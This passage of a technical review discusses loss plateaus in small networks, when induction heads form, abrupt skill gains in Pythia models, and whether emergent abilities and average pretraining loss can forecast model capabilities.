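Plateaus also occur in models without attention. Sahasrabudhe (2026), in *Marginals Before Conditionals*, found them in recurrent networks and gated MLPs as well as transformers. In the task, each six-character string has K possible answers, and a two-character selector determines which one is correct. The main experiments used a four-layer transformer with about 600,000 parameters, trained repeatedly on a fixed set of D examples.

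The transformer first learned the K possible answers to each string but did not use the selector to choose between them. Its loss therefore plateaued very close to log K, the loss from guessing uniformly among those answers.

The length of the plateau depended on the dataset size D but not on K. With 10,000 examples, it lasted about 1,600 steps whether K was 5, 10, 20 or 36. As D increased from 3,000 to 36,000 examples, the plateau grew from 450 to 8,750 steps, roughly in proportion to D^1.19, so doubling the dataset made it about 2.3 times as long. With 128 examples per batch, the network had seen each example about 19 times by the end of the plateau on the smallest dataset and about 31 times on the largest. In the biography experiment described earlier, by contrast, the number of exposures per person stayed roughly constant.

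The exponent is uncertain. A separate set of runs gave 1.70 for transformers, 1.62 for gated MLPs and 1.47 for recurrent networks. All of these values are above 1, and Sahasrabudhe has no explanation for that.

He also varied the learning rate, which scales the size of each update. Raising it from 0.0003 to 0.002 lengthened the plateau from 2,100 to 7,550 steps. At 0.005 the network never learned the task. Smaller batches also lengthened the plateau, but the size of this effect depends heavily on the unit used to measure the plateau.

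| Batch size | Steps to leave the plateau | Examples processed |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 23,200 | 742,000 |
| 64 | 7,200 | 461,000 |
| 128 | 3,200 | 410,000 |
| 256 | 1,600 | 410,000 |
| 512 | 1,000 | 512,000 |

The difference is 23-fold in steps but only 1.8-fold in examples.

Sahasrabudhe explains these results with a saddle point. He measured the curvature of the loss around the network's weights during the plateau. For K = 20, the strongest upward curvature was about 2.8, more than 500 times the strongest downward curvature of about 0.005. Successive weight changes pointed in almost unrelated directions during the plateau and then lined up as the loss dropped.

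Higher learning rates and smaller batches both make training noisier. In this account, the noise mostly pushes the network along the steep directions, which don't lead off the plateau, and so makes it harder to follow the shallow one. Sahasrabudhe did not measure the direction of the noise, so this part of his explanation is untested. Noise should help, however, if the network is stuck in a dip with a barrier around it. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes that situation and finds that the network escapes sooner as noise increases. The two accounts are compatible if the networks are in differently shaped parts of the loss landscape.

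A plateau may also be near a saddle rather than exactly at one. In the simplified transformer analyzed in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), the loss has small slopes where a pure saddle would be flat, and these slopes determine how long the plateau lasts.

Most of Sahasrabudhe's results come from one seed per setting, which is the bigger weakness. When he ran three seeds at each of nine settings, the standard deviation of plateau length was between 22% and 71% of the mean, with a median of 31%. If plateau lengths follow a lognormal distribution with a 31% spread, two runs with identical settings would differ by a factor of 1.8 or more about one time in six. The effect of batch size on plateau length, measured in training examples, could therefore easily be chance, especially as it compares the extremes of five runs. A 3.6-fold difference would be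 very unlikely with a 31% spread, but would occur about one time in six with a 71% spread.

The runs with three seeds give mixed support for the learning-rate effect. With 20,000 examples, raising the rate from 0.002 to 0.003 increased the average plateau from 5,750 to 30,300 steps, an increase far larger than the variation between seeds. With 10,000 examples, rates of 0.003, 0.005 and 0.007 gave average plateaus of 5,950, 9,867 and 8,533 steps. The plateau's growth with dataset size is better supported, because it is consistent across ten datasets and spans a nearly 20-fold range of plateau lengths.

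Lowering the learning rate can't shorten the plateau indefinitely, because very small updates barely move the weights. When Gopalani and Hu trained with plain SGD, learning rates below 0.1 typically made the plateau much longer. *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* (2026) identifies an intermediate rate that minimises the data a simpler type of network needs to escape the plateau. The learning rates Sahasrabudhe tested were probably mostly above the best value for his task.

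## Do plateaus show that capabilities emerge suddenly?

Plateaus in small networks show that a network can acquire an ability suddenly during training. But the dispute over emergence began with comparisons of finished models of different sizes.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues reported that on several tasks, such as multi-digit arithmetic, accuracy stayed near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rose steeply. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring method creates many of these jumps. Suppose an answer has ten digits and earns credit only if all ten are right. A model that gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, scores p^10. As p rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score goes from 0.1% to 2.8% to 35%.

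Loss falls whenever a model assigns more probability to the right token, even if another token is still more likely, so a sudden drop in loss can't come from all-or-nothing scoring. It is less clear whether language models acquire abilities this suddenly during pretraining, and whether that would explain the jumps in ability between model sizes.

### When induction heads form

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues gave an early example from pretraining in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). Induction heads formed during a short period early in training, when the models also abruptly got better at using earlier text to predict later text and the loss curve had a visible bump.

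Aoyama and colleagues looked for a formula that predicts when this happens. They trained models of 50 to 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text each, varying the batch size B (texts per update) and the context size C (tokens per text). They also used six published models from the Pythia family, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters. To date the onset, they measured how strongly a head attends to the right token when a random sequence appears for the second time. Across 35 models, the number of updates before onset was roughly

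U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62).

The constant e^13.26 is about 574,000. With B = 16 and C = 1,024, the denominator is 2.79 × 73.5 ≈ 205, which gives about 2,800 updates. Each update covers 16 × 1,024 = 16,384 tokens, so the model has trained on about 46 million tokens by then. Doubling the batch size reduces the number of updates to about 2,170 but raises the number of tokens to 71 million.

The experimenters repeated six settings with three seeds each. The table compares the formula with the averages of those runs.

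| Batch size | Context size | Updates, formula | Updates, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 |

Most of these differences are smaller than the gaps between saved checkpoints, which were 10 million tokens apart for much of the relevant period and 100 million apart later. The formula is clearly wrong only for the context size of 2,048. It predicts that doubling the context from 1,024 should reduce the number of updates by 35%, but the reduction was only about 11%.

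Predicted and observed token counts correlate at 0.986. This overstates the formula's accuracy, because batch size and context size enter both counts. In a stricter test, Aoyama and colleagues fitted the formula to 28 models at a time and predicted the number of updates for the other seven. The formula explained 77% to 93% of the variance, which is still very good with only three fitted parameters.

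Longer contexts bring onset after fewer updates here, whereas longer inputs delayed learning in the associative-recall task of Zucchet and colleagues. Aoyama and colleagues attribute the difference to three effects of a longer context. The model sees more tokens per update, and natural text contains more repeated pairs of tokens to learn from, but the right token is harder to find among more distractors. The recall task mostly isolates the third effect. In natural text, the first two seem to dominate until they level off, which would also explain the miss at 2,048. A longer context still delays onset when measured in tokens. At a batch size of 16, doubling the context to 2,048 raises the formula's estimate from 46 million to 60 million tokens.

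To study repetition separately, the experimenters controlled the share of passages that contained a repeated pair. More repetition made induction heads stronger and made them form faster once they had started, but it did not detectably change when they began to form. The experiment tested so few settings that it could have missed a moderate effect. When only 30% of passages had a repeated pair, no induction heads formed. The same ability can therefore appear steeply, gradually or never, depending on the text.

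In one experiment, all-or-nothing scoring hid a sudden gain, whereas the usual worry is that it makes gradual gains look sudden. With 512 texts per batch, the model seemed to have failed to learn when judged by its accuracy at completing repeated sequences, but the average rank of the correct token among the 50,257 in the vocabulary improved abruptly.

### Jumps in the Pythia models

Baherwani and colleagues looked for jumps in other abilities in Pythia models of 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. The models had to complete a repeated string, finish a word that had appeared earlier, continue a numbered list, or name the recipient in a sentence about two people. They counted an ability as present once the model gave the correct token the highest probability.

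In the plotted runs, the probability of the right token stayed very small and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. Despite wide variation between seeds, the jump came earlier on average in larger models. All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million learned to complete the string.

The jumps may be more gradual than they look, because the checkpoints after step 512 are 1,000 steps apart and each step covers about 2.1 million tokens. A change between neighbouring checkpoints could have taken 2 billion tokens. That is under 1% of the models' training, but more than twice the wait that the formula above gives before induction heads start to form in these models.

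Probability can also exaggerate a jump, even though it is continuous. Suppose the log-odds of the right token rise steadily from −8 to 2. The probability stays below 5% for the first half of the rise, then reaches 88% by the end. But the loss on that token already falls from 8 to about 3 in the first half. A flat loss followed by a drop, as in the small-network experiments, is therefore stronger evidence of suddenness than a jump in probability.

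Each task in the main analysis was a single prompt. Different prompts for the same task showed the jump at different times, so an average over many prompts would rise more gradually than any one of them. The models still used some of the same attention heads across prompts. For string completion in the largest models, the 16 most important heads for each prompt overlapped almost five times as much as random sets would.

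To test whether attention caused the jumps, Baherwani and colleagues copied attention patterns from the first checkpoint that had an ability into the checkpoint before it. Patching the 16 heads with the largest individual effects recovered most of the missing probability, but this brings the ability forward by only one checkpoint. In the matrix experiment, where 46,000 steps separated the two networks, transplanted attention had no effect by itself. In copying tasks, an attention pattern that points to the right token also already contains much of the answer. The test shows that the model lacked the right attention patterns just before the jump, but it can't show what delayed the ability earlier in training.

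The timing can also depend on what a model is trained on first. In one experiment, 160-million-parameter models trained on artificial sequences before ordinary text tended to learn word repetition sooner. Numbered lists showed no consistent gain. These results are preliminary because the experiment used only four seeds and the runs differed widely.

### Does model size matter?

Aoyama and colleagues found no effect of model size on when induction heads form, whereas larger models learned sooner in the Pythia experiments. Imprecision may explain some of the disagreement. The estimated effect in Aoyama and colleagues' study is almost exactly zero, but the 95% confidence interval is wide enough that a 410-million-parameter model could start forming induction heads anywhere from 35% sooner to about 50% later than a 14-million-parameter one.

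The measures also differ, since one is when attention starts to change and the other is when the first correct answer appears. That probably isn't the main reason the results differ, because size still had no significant effect when Aoyama and colleagues used the accuracy curve.

The abilities themselves are a more likely explanation. An induction head needs only two attention layers, and it constantly helps predict ordinary text. The formula puts its onset near step 390 in Pythia models of every size. Completing a long string or finding the right recipient can require several heads to learn complementary patterns, and a larger model has more heads that might learn them. Word repetition fits this explanation less well because it is an induction task, yet larger models also learned it sooner on average. But the early Pythia checkpoints are at steps 256, 512 and 1,000, which makes modest differences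 in timing hard to measure.

### Smooth curves made of jumps

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a language model's overall loss can fall smoothly even if the model acquires abilities in jumps. In this account, the model learns many separate skills, each abruptly, starting with the most useful.

Abrupt gains in individual skills can add up to a smooth fall in total loss. Suppose the k-th skill is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+α), and learning it lowers the loss by a fixed amount wherever it is needed. After the first n skills are learned, the loss that remains to be removed is proportional to the sum of 1/k^(1+α) over all k above n, which is close to 1/(α·n^α), a smooth power law. The next skill removes a fraction of about α/n of what remains, so with α = 0.5 the thousandth skill removes only about 0.05%.

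The numbered-list task in the Pythia experiments came from this work, and the jump there supports the idea for one skill. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2026) offers a method for finding other jumps that the overall loss curve hides, by grouping examples whose losses change together. A smooth loss curve is poor evidence of whether every ability improves gradually or some improve suddenly, because either can produce a smooth curve.

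Even when an individual jump in performance is sudden, the mechanism behind it may develop gradually inside the network. In Gopalani and Hu's experiment, attention to the correct positions rose while the loss was almost flat.

### From training to scale

Sudden learning during training can produce a jump between model sizes, but it doesn't have to. Induction heads form abruptly, yet in Aoyama and colleagues' measurements larger models did not form them any earlier. With enough training, small and large models would all have them, so a comparison of finished models would show no jump.

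Chance can make the jump look sharper for abilities that larger models do learn sooner. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2026), Zhao, Qin and colleagues found that models of the same size often split into two groups, one that solves a task and one that fails, depending on the random seed. Larger models were more likely to succeed.

Suppose 20% of runs succeed at one model size and 80% at the next. A researcher who trains one model of each size has a 64% chance (0.8 × 0.8) of seeing the smaller one fail and the larger one succeed. That result looks like a threshold in size, although only the probability of success changed. Training ten models of each size would show the change in probability, but few developers can afford to train their largest models that many times. Most comparisons across sizes therefore can't distinguish a real threshold from chance differences between random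 seeds.

Schaeffer and colleagues are right about one source of apparent jumps, but their argument doesn't explain all of them. Some abilities appear suddenly during training even on measures that give partial credit. The original claim about sudden gains with scale needs further evidence, because training length, seeds and scoring can each produce the same apparent jump.

### Forecasting from average loss

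Du, Zeng and colleagues' *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) plots abilities against pretraining loss instead of model size or computation. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, similarly argued that developers should compare models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and its logarithm is the average loss.

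According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He agreed that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, describes the concern that a limit on pretraining would encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own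 alignment problems. Developers could also use the time to find better ways to train models.

Models with the same loss can differ considerably in ability. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that at constant perplexity, reasoning models with downloadable weights improve about half as fast as the best such models do overall. He is unsure whether this holds for closed models.

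The loss trend across models can also change. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that log-perplexity across OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. The graph looks like a plateau followed by a drop, but each point is a different model, so the drop doesn't show a single model learning abruptly.

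Research into plateaus suggests a further limit to forecasting from average loss, though neither Pachocki's proposal nor Kaplan's reply, in the parts described here, rests on that research. Suppose a skill matters for one token in 10,000, and learning it raises the probability of the right token from 1% to 90%. The loss on those tokens falls by ln 90 ≈ 4.5, but the average loss falls by only 0.00045. If OpenAI's figures use natural logarithms, that drop is about a fiftieth of a year's improvement at the pre-2026 rate.

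A developer could therefore predict the average accurately and still miss when such a skill arrives. In a comment that appears in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky similarly said of OpenAI's graph that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.
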